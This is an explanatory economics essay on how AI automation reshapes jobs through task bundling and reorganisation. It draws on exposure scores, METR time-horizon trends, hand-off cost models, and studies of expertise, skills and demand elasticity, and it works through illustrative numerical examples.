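# How automation changes jobs through task bundling and reorganisation, and whether firms can reorganise as fast as AI improves

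## Tasks, jobs and the question of pace

Task bundling is the grouping of separate tasks into a job that one person does for one wage. Most technologies, AI included, take over some of those tasks and leave others, so the effect on workers depends partly on what the employer does with the remaining tasks. A firm can keep the job with fewer tasks, fill the freed hours with other work, split the remaining tasks between specialists, merge them into another job, or eliminate the post. These choices have become more pressing because AI models now improve from month to month, while firms have usually taken years to reorganise around a new technology.

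A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can perform. A radiologist's tasks include reading scans, writing reports on them, discussing difficult cases with the doctors who ordered the scans and, in many hospitals, taking biopsies and supervising trainees. A job is the set of tasks that a firm assigns to one worker and pays for with one wage. Two radiologists can have quite different jobs. One might read scans from home all night for a remote-reading company, while another spends half the week with patients. Statisticians put both jobs in the same occupation, which is a category of similar jobs.

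Automation means that AI completes a task with no human involved, as when software clears a normal chest X-ray and sends out the report. Augmentation means that AI does part of a task while a human directs or checks it, as when software marks a shadow on an X-ray and a radiologist decides what it is. Both terms describe tasks, and they become ambiguous when applied to jobs, because automating one task often augments the person who does the others. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans gives the example of a radiologist who no longer sorts routine scans by urgency and has more time for diagnosis that draws on several kinds of evidence. David Autor's MIT lecture slides, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), classify cases by whether automation removes the expert part of a job or the supporting tasks. Ride-hailing removed the need for expertise in taxi driving,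 whereas accounting software took over supporting tasks and left the expert work to accountants.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Most current work starts from the task approach, whose best-known version is in Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). It treats production as a set of tasks, each done by either labour or capital (machines and software). Technology changes who does what, with three effects. Automation moves tasks from labour to capital (the displacement effect), which always lowers labour's share of income. It also makes production cheaper, which raises output and therefore the demand for labour in the tasks people still do (the productivity effect). Finally, innovation creates new tasks in which people have the advantage (the reinstatement effect), which always raises labour's share.

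An invented example shows how the first two effects compete. An economy produces 100 units of income, spending is divided equally among a hundred tasks, and people do sixty of them, so the wage bill is 60. If machines take over six of those tasks, people receive 54% of income, and total output would have to grow by about 11% to bring the wage bill back to 60. If the machines do the six tasks at half the old cost, output rises by only about 4%, other prices held fixed, and the wage bill falls to about 56. The machines would have to cost roughly a sixth of what the workers did to keep the wage bill at 60. Automation that is only slightly cheaper than people is therefore worse for labour than automation that is far cheaper. If people then took on six new tasks that replaced six done by machines, their share of income would return to 60%.

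Acemoglu and Restrepo applied this accounting to American industries. They attributed the slower growth of employment over the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and to weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. They inferred the balance of tasks from industry data on labour's share rather than counting tasks.

The simplest form of the framework leaves out jobs. It treats labour as a pool that moves to whichever tasks need it, so a worker who loses one task takes up another without friction. Autor points out that the distinction between tasks and jobs does not matter when there is only one type of labour and tasks are not bundled. It starts to matter once firms bundle tasks, because the same task can be central to one occupation and incidental to another.

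### What an exposure score measures

Researchers studying which occupations AI will affect usually start with exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could perform or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. *GPTs Are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, 2024) introduced exposure scores that many later studies use. It took its task lists from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database covering roughly a thousand occupations. Human annotators and GPT-4 each judged whether access to a language model would cut the time each task takes by at least half, at equal quality. They put a task in one group if a plain chatbot would save that much time and in a second if the saving would also require extra software on top of the model, and they counted the rest as unexposed.

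An occupation's score is a share of its tasks. Suppose an occupation has 20 tasks, with six in the chatbot group and eight in the group that needs extra software. The narrow score counts only the chatbot group, so it is 6 out of 20, or 0.3. The broad score counts both groups and is 0.7. A middle version gives the second group half weight and is 0.5.

The test is about speed, with a person still doing the task. A score of 0.5 does not mean that machines can do half the work, much less that half the jobs will disappear. Employers hire people for whole jobs, and someone must still do the tasks that remain.

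Suppose a hospital has four radiologists who each work 40 hours a week and spend 24 of them reading scans. If AI halves the reading time, it frees 48 hours a week across the department, equivalent to 1.2 jobs. The hospital can cut at most one job, and only if the remaining three radiologists can cover the consultations, biopsies and night shifts that four covered before. A smaller hospital with one radiologist frees 12 hours but still needs a radiologist, unless it can share one with a neighbouring hospital. Either hospital might instead scan more patients, since quicker reading shortens the queue. The job's exposure score is the same in all these cases, but the number of radiologists could fall by a quarter, stay the same or rise.

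Gans adds that an average conceals how exposure is distributed across a job. It may be concentrated in a few tasks or spread thinly over all of them, and the exposed tasks may be peripheral or may determine the quality of everything else. Automation can also raise pay while it cuts employment, or the reverse, depending on whether the tasks that disappear needed more or less expertise than those that stay. Gans therefore treats an exposure measure as a guide to where to look. A reader's comment on the essay, which seems right, adds that scores require tasks to be stable, countable units, but where one task stops and the next begins depends partly on how an organisation divides its work.

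Measures of exposure also don't show how much an occupation actually uses AI. According to a review of labour-market research published by Brookings, several clerical and office occupations rank high on potential exposure but low on actual use, and the various exposure measures don't fully agree with each other. When a study finds falling employment in "exposed" occupations, the result may therefore depend partly on which measure the researchers chose.

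### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of how fast AI is improving is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it has a 50% chance of completing. To measure a task's length, METR has skilled people do it and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then runs the model on each task several times, fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

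*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It put OpenAI's model o3 at around 110 minutes. A later update by METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of about 131 days since 2023. The most recent figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. It found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year, and that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days.

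METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results and explanations, stresses that a time horizon describes how hard tasks are for people. Agents usually finish them several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer would care a lot about which of these groups a given task fell into.

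METR measures a task's length by how long it takes somebody new to the project, like a freelancer in the first week. An employee who knows the code and the clients would finish many of the same tasks sooner, so a task METR rates at 27 hours would often take an experienced worker less time. The tasks are self-contained, can be marked by a computer, and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found that time horizons in other fields grew at similar rates but were at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. It also found that agents do markedly worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test does.

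The November update covered some messier work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models do worse on hard-to-score tasks like these than on easily checked ones, and may be improving more slowly, but Kinniment and colleagues do find improvement.

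In a reanalysis titled *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous researcher ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for people who tried a task and failed. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian's (2026) reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore far easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The trend is solid, but doublings do not all add the same amount of ability, much less the same amount of work that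 an employer could hand over.

Tests on actual office work give lower estimates of what AI can do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two strongest, on real tasks at the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of an employee. The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google published on work inside the two companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The extrapolation probably accounts for some of that gap, since Naam's comparison converts scores on a general capability index into METR-style horizons, but conversion error alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

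### What has to change inside a firm

If a model that reliably reads chest X-rays arrived at the four-radiologist hospital tomorrow, the payroll would be the same the day after. The hospital would first have to decide which scans go to the model and which to a person. Then it would have to settle the hand-offs, the points at which one worker or machine passes unfinished work to another, who must recover its context. For example, someone has to receive the scans the model is unsure about, with enough information to avoid starting again. Next, the hospital would have to revise its job descriptions. Gans describes two options for a radiology department in this position. One is a broad role that combines consulting with other doctors and overseeing the model. The other splits the work between a senior clinician who consults and a specialist who oversees the model. Each option needs different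 people and different reporting lines. The wage bill changes only when the hospital advertises a different post or leaves one unfilled.

Reorganisation here means changing which tasks belong to which jobs, the order in which people and machines do the work, or who reports to whom. The reorganisation lag is the time between a technology becoming able to do the work and firms rearranging work to use it. Economists have measured what technologies can do far more closely than they have measured this lag. Autor writes in his slides that almost all research and theory on AI concerns the individual worker and that "we know almost nothing" about the organisational side, though history suggests that firms must change to adopt new technologies.

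If the doubling time held, a firm that designed a new workflow around today's models and took three years to finish it would find that horizons had doubled ten times by then, a roughly thousandfold increase. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, but it shows why a single well-planned redesign, the usual way of absorbing a new technology, may suit AI badly.

People who argue about pace often treat three claims as one, though each needs different evidence. One claim is that large effects on productivity or employment require reorganisation. Researchers can test it by comparing firms that redesigned work around AI with firms that adopted the same tools without reorganising. The claim could fail if, for instance, models became good enough to do a whole existing job, including the hand-offs, because an employer could then replace a worker with a model without reorganising.

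Another claim is that firms reorganise slowly. The time firms took to reorganise around earlier technologies provides some evidence. The claim could hold only for established firms, since new ones have no old arrangement to undo.

The strongest claim is that slow reorganisation is what currently limits AI's effect on the labour market, which most studies so far find to be small or hard to separate from other causes. This doesn't follow from the other two claims, because reorganisation could be both necessary and slow while something else limits the effect. Hong's result suggests that models may not yet do real tasks to an employer's standard, in which case redesigning jobs faster would gain little. Another possible limit is that the work AI does well may be a small share of the economy. Autor's slides reproduce a calculation by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of what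 would happen if AI made software production infinitely productive, assuming that tasks substitute poorly for one another (an elasticity of one half). Software is about 2% of GDP, and output would rise by about 2% (a factor of 1/(1 − 0.02)), because everything else becomes the constraint.

Unlike the other two claims, the claim about limits affects how suddenly employment could change. If slow reorganisation is the constraint, unused AI capability is building up, and employment could shift quickly once firms learn to use it. If the models are the constraint, there is no such build-up, and the labour market should change roughly in step with what the models can do on real work.

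## Why firms combine several tasks in one job

A firm's reasons for grouping tasks into one job partly determine how hard it is for the firm to reorganise around AI. For example, a hospital could hire a different person for each of a radiologist's tasks, but it hires radiologists to do them all and pays them a specialist's wage even for phoning surgeons. Economists usually explain such choices as a trade-off. Splitting work lets people specialise and lets the employer pay less for the easier tasks, while combining it avoids hand-offs.

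### What firms gain by splitting work

The classic case for splitting work into separate jobs is Adam Smith's pin factory, where one worker drew out the wire, another straightened it and another cut it. In *Labor Quality, the Demand for Skills, and Market Selection* (1977), the economist Sherwin Rosen used the same example to observe that a crudely organised workshop employs pin makers, while a better organised one employs wire stretchers and point sharpeners, although both carry out the same steps. These steps can be divided into jobs in different ways, so technology alone almost never determines which tasks a job contains.

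In Rosen's model, the gain from splitting tasks between workers comes from comparative advantage: workers differ in what they give up when they switch tasks. Suppose each finished case needs one analysis and one report. Ana can do six analyses or six reports a day, and Ben can do two analyses or four reports. Ana is better at both, but she gives up a whole analysis for each report she writes, while Ben gives up only half of one. Working separately, they finish about 4.3 cases a day. If Ben writes only reports, and Ana does five analyses and one report, they finish five. Ana's job then includes both tasks only because Ben can't write enough reports. If the firm hires a second worker like Ben, Ana does only analysis, so the content of her job depends on who else the firm can hire.

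Rosen deliberately left out the gains from practice, but they are central to Becker and Murphy's *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992). In their model, workers start out identical and become different by specialising, as a surgeon who operates every day gets better at it than a doctor who operates occasionally. These gains alone would push specialisation as far as the market allowed, which was Smith's view. Becker and Murphy argued that the cost of coordinating specialists usually stops it much sooner. In their view, this cost arises because people shirk more when they receive a smaller share of the output, one specialist can hold up all the others, and communication fails.

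Their model divides all the tasks equally among a team of *n* people, so a larger team means narrower jobs. In its simplest form, net output per person is

*y* = *AH*ᵞ*n*ᶿ − *λn*ᵝ

Here *A* is the level of technology, *H* is general knowledge, *θ* measures how much people gain by concentrating on fewer tasks, *λ* is the level of coordination costs and *β* measures how quickly those costs grow with team size. At the best team size, one more member would add as much to coordination costs per person as to output per person. In an invented example, a team of *n* people might produce 6√*n* per person, with coordination costs of *n* per person. Teams of four and sixteen would both net 8 per person, and a team of nine would net the maximum, 9. The best team size would be the same in a town of fifty workers as in a town of fifty thousand. If coordination costs halved, the best team would have 36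 people, and each would do a quarter as many tasks as before.

Becker and Murphy support this with examples. Most paediatricians don't specialise in one childhood disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong and would have to take the child to several doctors. Liver disease and cancer do have specialists, because they require enough knowledge to justify the extra coordination. As medical knowledge grew, the share of American physicians who specialised rose from probably no more than 15% in the nineteenth century to over 75%. Cities also have many competing specialists with the same skills, which shouldn't happen if market size were what limited specialisation. Becker and Murphy don't measure coordination costs, however, and they concede that a defender of Smith could say that apparently identical specialists differ in quality or serve separate local markets.

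### What a broad job costs

In Becker and Murphy's model, all workers earn the same, but real firms also have to consider that tasks require different levels of expertise. In Gans's *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026), a job's wage is the price of its most expert task. Adding easier tasks to the job therefore means paying an expert's wage for work that a lower-paid worker could do, but if the firm gives those tasks to someone else, that person must reconstruct the earlier work.

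*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a professor who wipes the board at a professor's rate of pay. A cleaner would do it for less, but the professor would have to find one mid-lecture and explain what to do while the students waited, so the university saves money by leaving the chore with the professor.

In this example with invented numbers, a firm handles cases that each need, in order, an intake interview (2 hours at $20 an hour), an analysis (3 hours at $60) and a report (3 hours at $40). Each job pays the rate of its highest-paid task for all its hours, and each worker who takes over a case spends *h* extra hours recovering the context. The firm can divide the work in four ways.

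| Design | Cost per case | 1-hour hand-offs | 1.4-hour hand-offs | 2-hour hand-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One job | $480 | $480 | $480 | $480 |
| Intake and analysis in one job, report in another | $420 + $40*h* | $460 | $476 | $500 |
| Intake in one job, analysis and report in another | $400 + $60*h* | $460 | $484 | $520 |
| Three jobs | $340 + $100*h* | $440 | $480 | $540 |

One person should do everything if each hand-off takes 2 hours, but the firm should hire three people if it takes 1 hour. The firm can judge each split separately. Giving the report to a cheaper writer saves $20 an hour for 3 hours, or $60. Each hour the writer spends catching up costs $40, so this split saves money only if the hand-off takes less than 90 minutes. Giving intake to a clerk saves $40 an hour for 2 hours, or $80. The analyst, who costs $60 an hour, then has to catch up, so this split saves money only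 if the hand-off takes less than 80 minutes. The firm should therefore have three jobs if hand-offs take less than 80 minutes, split off only the report if they take between 80 and 90 minutes, and keep a single job if they take longer.

Intake is the easiest task but the harder one to split off, because it comes before the most expensive task. Whether splitting a job saves money depends on the wage of the worker who has to catch up after the handoff, as well as the wage of the worker who gives up the task.

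The example assumes that the firm has enough cases to keep a clerk busy. With 1-hour hand-offs, each case needs 2 hours of a clerk's time and 4 hours each from an analyst and a writer, so a full-time clerk can serve two analysts and two writers handling four cases a day. A firm with one case a day would pay the clerk to sit idle most of the day, unless it could hire by the hour. Smith's limit therefore still matters for small employers.

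The example also assumes that every hand-off takes equally long. Demirer and colleagues point out that some stages of work are easier to hand off, such as when somebody has finished a design or signed off a specification that the next person can use without much explanation. Suppose the analysis produces clear findings that the writer can absorb in half an hour, while the analyst still needs two hours to make sense of someone else's interview notes. The cheapest design then combines intake and analysis in one job and gives the report to someone else. It costs $440 a case, compared with $480 for either a single job or three separate jobs.

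The wage rule matters even more. Demirer and colleagues assume that a job pays for the sum of the skills it requires, because a worker has to learn each one, and that the sender bears the cost of the hand-off. Under these assumptions, the one-person job in the example would pay $120 an hour and cost $960 a case, and three jobs would remain cheapest until each hand-off took 5 hours. They acknowledge that their assumption that skills do not overlap is a simplification. An analyst who can interpret a client's records probably needs little extra training to conduct the interview, so Gans's rule is more accurate in this case. Demirer and colleagues' rule would fit better if a job required someone to be both a good surgeon and a good accountant.

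Firms rarely record how long hand-offs take. Lee and Makridis (2023), in *A Task-Interdependency Model of Complex Collaboration Towards Human-Centered Crowd Work*, define coordination intensity as the time a worker spends on context because their tasks depend on tasks assigned to others, and they built an index of it for occupations from the O*NET database. The index helps to rank occupations, but a firm deciding where to split a job would need to know the coordination time each possible split would create. Evidence on how AI is changing bundles is also thin, according to *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork.

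### What else holds tasks together

Some tasks are costly to separate for reasons that a fixed number of catch-up hours doesn't capture well. The economist Luis Garicano gives three such reasons in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, which draws on *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026). A bundle is strong if separating its tasks costs the firm a lot and weak if it costs little.

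Firms combine tasks partly because they can't always predict how hard a piece of work will be. A firm can send easy work to a lower-paid worker and hard work to an expert only if it can tell them apart in advance, and a customer who calls about a small bug may turn out to have a much bigger problem with the account. Garicano's co-author Yanhui Wu spent time at a customer-service firm in Hangzhou that had used a specialised AI model for two years. A senior manager there said that separating routine work from delicate work would mean too much switching between the AI and people. That is one manager's opinion, but simple arithmetic shows when it would be right.

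Suppose a routine call takes 10 minutes and a difficult one takes 30, and a clerk earns $20 an hour and an expert $60. The clerk answers every call, takes 10 minutes to recognise a difficult one, and passes it to the expert, who spends 5 minutes catching up and 30 on the problem. This costs less than having experts answer every call if fewer than 44% of calls are difficult. Unpredictability therefore justifies a broad job only if difficult cases are common or the hand-off is especially damaging, as it might be if an angry customer had to explain everything twice.

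Another reason is that doing one task can make a person better at another. In Garicano's example, a radiologist who has spoken to the patient and looked at the clinical record reads the scan better than one who sees only the image. In the three-task firm, suppose an analyst who conducted the interview finishes the analysis half an hour sooner. Moving intake to a clerk then loses that half hour as well as the catch-up time, so the move is worthwhile only if the hand-off takes less than 50 minutes. Better notes might shorten the hand-off, but they may not replace what the analyst would have learned from the conversation. Doing both tasks may also reduce mistakes, which a calculation based on hours would not count.

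The last reason is that credit and blame are hard to assign when people share the work. Garicano takes this from the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, who argued that when several people produce something jointly, it is hard to tell what each contributed. If one person does the interview and another the analysis, and the conclusion is wrong, each can blame the other. If one person does both, the firm knows whom to hold responsible. For example, banks and regulators rely on an accountant's signature on an audit, and the accountant who signs carries the legal risk.

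This is probably the least decisive of the three reasons. A firm will have someone check the work at each stage if that costs less than paying an expert to do everything. Worries about misconduct can even lead firms to split jobs. Many companies don't let the person who approves payments also record them, because one person doing both could more easily hide a theft.

### What the trade-off leaves out

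The law sets some job boundaries regardless of cost. Ben West notes in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* (2025) that patients may not legally use AI in place of a human radiologist. Even if reading a scan were easy to separate from the rest of the job, a hospital's choices would depend on who had to approve the result. Union agreements can also reserve tasks for one trade, so that an electrician has to wait for a carpenter to remove a panel.

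Firms also combine tasks out of habit, since a manager filling a vacancy will often advertise the job that the last person did. Becker and Murphy assume that teams are organised efficiently, which they consider a good approximation in competitive markets, but a firm can lose very little by organising its jobs somewhat inefficiently. With 1.4-hour hand-offs, all four designs in the example cost between $476 and $484 a case. Gans similarly finds that when technology changes smoothly, the saving from adjusting job boundaries is small compared with the change in what the jobs contain. The fact that one person does several tasks therefore doesn't show that they are expensive to separate, because the firm may never have tried.

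Workers usually cannot rent out one skill to one firm and another skill to a second, so an employer hires the whole person. *Matching Workers' Skills and Firms' Technologies* (Chone and Kramarz, 2022) models what happens when outsourcing and online platforms let workers sell their skills separately. In the model, people with a balanced mix of skills gain because they can sell each skill where it is worth most, while specialists lose. Swedish data on workers' skills and employers suggest that the position of generalists has improved over time.

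Workers also care about what they do all day. Smith himself, as Becker and Murphy note, thought that a life spent on a few simple operations made people "stupid" and "ignorant". Tasks that people enjoy create the opposite problem. In Gans's *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, workers willingly put unpaid time into such tasks, and an employer who sets a minimum number of paid hours for each task can't stop them from doing more. An analyst who likes talking to clients may keep doing long interviews after the firm has hired a clerk to do them.

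## What partial automation does when the job stays the same

Suppose software takes over one of a worker's tasks and the same worker keeps doing the rest. Firms often reorganise the job too, but holding it fixed isolates the effect of automation. Pay and headcount can still rise or fall, depending on what the worker does with the freed time, how hard the remaining tasks are, how well that worker does them, and how much more customers buy when the work becomes cheaper or better.

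### Freed time goes to the remaining tasks

Anyone who adds up the exposed tasks in a job assumes that the tasks are separable, meaning that automating one has no effect on the value of the others. On that assumption, a machine that takes over one of three equal tasks removes a third of the labour. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) instead assumes that task qualities multiply, so one botched task spoils good work on the rest. The idea comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who named it after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks, and the firm can rent a machine that does any one of them at a fixed quality.

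Suppose a job has three tasks, the quality of each equals the share of the day the worker spends on it, and output is the product of the three qualities. A worker who splits the day evenly produces 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/27. If a machine does one task at quality *m*, the worker can spend half the day on each of the other two, and output becomes *m* × 1/2 × 1/2, or *m*/4. Ignoring rent, the machine is worth using once *m* exceeds 4/27, about 0.15. The worker did that task at quality 0.33, so a machine less than half as good can still be worth using. If the machine also does a second task at quality *m*, the worker spends the whole day on the third and output is *m*², which is higher than *m*/4 once *m* exceeds 1/4.

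Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism and conclude from it that exposure indices overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other. A machine that matches the worker's old quality on one task automates a third of the job by the usual count. But the worker still works all day, and output rises from 1/27 to 1/12, which is 2.25 times its old level. If the machine later becomes twice as good, output doubles even though the worker does nothing differently. Some of that gain can go into wages.

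The mechanism also leads firms to automate tasks in groups rather than one at a time. Suppose the machine's quality is 0.5 and renting it costs 0.1 per task, measured in units of output. Automating one task leaves the firm with 0.025 after rent, less than the 0.037 it gets with no machine. Automating two leaves it with 0.05, so the firm automates two tasks or none.

All of this assumes that quality rises in proportion to time, which is generous. If quality rose only with the square root of time, the machine would have to be two-thirds as good as the person to be worth using on the first task. If extra time added nothing, it would have to be just as good as the person. A lawyer with more time can probably prepare a difficult case better, but a receptionist with twice as long for each visitor won't greet them twice as well. The focus mechanism is likely to matter most in jobs where people already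 feel they never have enough time to do the important part properly.

### The remaining work can need more or less expertise

In the hypothetical case-handling firm, one person does the whole case and earns an analyst's wage of $60 an hour. If software takes over the interview, the firm still needs an analyst at $60. If software takes over the analysis instead, the firm can hire anyone who can write the report, for $40 an hour.

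In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) modelled this and tested the model on four decades of American data. In their model, workers must be able to do every task in the occupation that machines don't, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter. Automating the easy tasks makes the experts more productive and raises their pay, but it also makes the job more demanding, so employment falls relative to other occupations. Automating the expert tasks lets less qualified people in, which raises employment and lowers pay.

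Their main example compares accounting clerks and inventory clerks, two jobs in which computers took over routine work. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, while inventory clerks lost much of the checking and calculating and kept counting, stocking and weighing.

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, number employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
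| Accounting clerks, real hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks, number employed | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks, real hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

An exposure score would treat the two occupations much alike.

Two illustrative occupations are weak evidence, so Autor and Thompson studied 303. They compared each occupation's tasks in a 1977 government dictionary of jobs with those in the 2018 version of O*NET, using a language model's numerical representation of each description to match tasks whose wording had changed. Tasks without a match had either disappeared or been added. They scored expertise by how rare the words in a description are and how closely they belong to one field. "Elasticity" counts as a sign of expertise because it is rare and nearly always about economics, while "pernicious" doesn't because it is rare but could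 appear in any field. The measure is crude, and it scores executives too low because their task descriptions are vague ("improve efficiency"), but it predicts pay even among occupations whose workers have similar education.

When the expertise an occupation required rose by a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade, its wages rose by about 1.8% relative to other occupations and its employment fell by about 5%. A 10% increase in the number of tasks went with 3.3% higher wages and 14% higher employment. More tasks therefore act like greater demand for the occupation, whereas higher expertise acts like a smaller supply of people who can do it.

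These are correlations, and something else could have changed both the tasks and the pay. To get closer to a cause, Autor and Thompson started from each occupation's routine tasks in 1977, because computers were going to take over many of them whatever else happened. They calculated how each occupation's average expertise would change if all of those tasks disappeared. Wages then fell where the calculation predicted a loss of expertise and rose by a similar amount where it predicted a gain.

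The employment half of this test is weaker. In the full sample, there is no detectable link between predicted expertise and employment. A link appears only after Autor and Thompson drop four occupations whose employment collapsed, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. They drop these because their model assumes that every job keeps some tasks that machines can't do, but the result therefore leaves out the cases in which automation went furthest.

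What happened to accounting clerks may have another explanation. Autor and Thompson assume that customers buy much more of a service when it gets cheaper, but they acknowledge that customers may already have had all the bookkeeping they wanted. Average pay could also have risen partly because less qualified clerks left. Autor and Thompson tried to separate this effect from raises for the clerks who stayed, but their data were not precise enough.

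### Workers in the same job gain or lose differently

Autor and Thompson rank expertise on a single scale, so anyone who can do the hard task can also do the easy one. Most people's skills are less tidy. Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, give each worker a separate skill level for every task. A worker's wage (in logarithms) is a pay level for the occupation plus the average of the worker's skills, weighted by the time that the job devotes to each task. When a machine takes over a task, the other tasks expand in proportion to fill the time. The wage effect of this reshuffling is

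share of time on the automated task × (average skill at the remaining tasks − skill at the automated task)

Suppose two paralegals spend 20% of their time reviewing documents and the rest with clients. The first has a skill of 1.0 at reviewing and 0.5 with clients, and the second has 0.2 and 0.7. Weighted by time, both average 0.6, so they earn the same. Once software reviews the documents, the first paralegal's average drops to 0.5 and the second's rises to 0.7. This creates a pay gap of about 22%, even though they still have the same job title and exposure score.

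To quantify this, Freund and Mann grouped about 19,000 O*NET task statements into 38 clusters and had a language model generate time diaries to estimate how long workers in each occupation spend on each cluster. They inferred people's skills from the jobs and wages of Americans whom a survey has followed since 1979. They then assumed that language models would automate part of each cluster, in proportion to the share of its tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated fully automatable.

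On average, workers in moderately exposed occupations gain because they spend more time on what they do best, while workers in highly exposed occupations lose because automation takes over what they do best. Outcomes vary widely, and the largest gains and the largest losses both occur among people who stay in highly exposed occupations. Those who lose tend to be stuck, because the jobs they would otherwise move to rely on the same skills and also pay them less. Newcomers whose skills suit the new mix of tasks gain by moving into these occupations.

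In the projection, social and manual skills become more valuable and analytical skills less valuable. Low earners do slightly better than high earners, because high earners have more analytical skills, but the average change is no more than about 3% at any point in the wage distribution. Without the reshuffling of tasks, the advantage for low earners disappears.

This projects what would happen if AI automated certain tasks, and several of its assumptions are favourable. Workers in the model don't learn, which probably overstates the losses of people who could retrain, but everyone always has a job, so the model can't show unemployment. The time shares are a language model's estimates rather than observations of people working. However, when Freund and Mann applied the model to the earlier automation of routine work, it reproduced the rise in pay for social skills that other researchers had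 measured.

The same logic affects how to interpret experiments inside firms. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) points out that automation's effect on inequality depends on whether people who are good at one task tend to be good at the others. Across a whole country they often are, but a single firm hires people of roughly similar overall ability, so someone who is better than a colleague at one task is likely to be worse at another. An experiment in one company could therefore find that AI narrows pay or performance gaps when the same tool would widen them across the economy, or the reverse.

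### How many workers the firm still needs

Higher output per worker does not settle how many workers a firm employs. Let each worker complete *q* cases a day for a daily wage *w*. If wages are the firm's only cost and competition makes it pass on every saving to customers (full pass-through), the price of a case is *w*/*q*. Suppose that the number of cases customers buy is proportional to the price raised to the power −*ε*. Here *ε* is the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Employment *L* is the number of cases sold divided by the number each worker completes:

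*L* ∝ (*w*/*q*)⁻ᵋ / *q* = *w*⁻ᵋ*q*ᵋ⁻¹

With wages unchanged, employment rises with productivity if *ε* is greater than 1, stays the same if *ε* equals 1, and falls if *ε* is less than 1.

In the firm that handles cases, software that takes over the two-hour interview cuts an eight-hour case to six hours and its price from $480 to $360. The firm has to sell a third more cases to keep all its staff. If the elasticity of demand is 2, it sells 78% more cases and needs a third more staff, but if the elasticity is 0.5, it sells only 15% more and needs 13% fewer staff. The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the extreme case of a calculator maker whose ten workers become ten times as productive while customers buy the same number of calculators, so nine of the workers lose their jobs.

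In practice, an elasticity just above 1 is rarely enough for employment to grow. If wages make up only half the price of a case and the rest is rent and other costs, saving a quarter of the labour cuts the price by 12.5%, and the elasticity has to exceed about 2.2. The threshold is the same if wages are the whole cost but the firm keeps half the saving as profit. Paying for the software, or paying the remaining staff more, raises the threshold further.

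The claim that exposure scores overstate displacement also depends on demand. In the three-task job, a machine that matched the worker's earlier quality raised output 2.25 times. If customers wanted no more than before, and would accept one excellent piece of work in place of two mediocre ones, the firm would need only 44% of its staff. That is a 56% cut, much larger than the one-third cut an exposure count implies. The focus mechanism protects jobs only if customers will pay for more or better work.

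Bank tellers are the usual example of an occupation saved by rising demand. Cash machines took over tellers' most common task. According to Dutt's *How to AI?*, each branch then needed fewer tellers, but branches became cheaper to run, banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers rose for about a quarter of a century. If each branch needs a third fewer tellers, banks need 50% more branches to keep the total steady, so the increase in branches was large. Lower running costs weren't the only cause, since American states were also loosening their restrictions on branch banking during those decades.

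A task count would have been a bad guide to what happened to bank tellers. Autor and Thompson classified every task that tellers had in 1977 as routine, so a forecaster working from their list might have expected the occupation to disappear soon after ATMs arrived.

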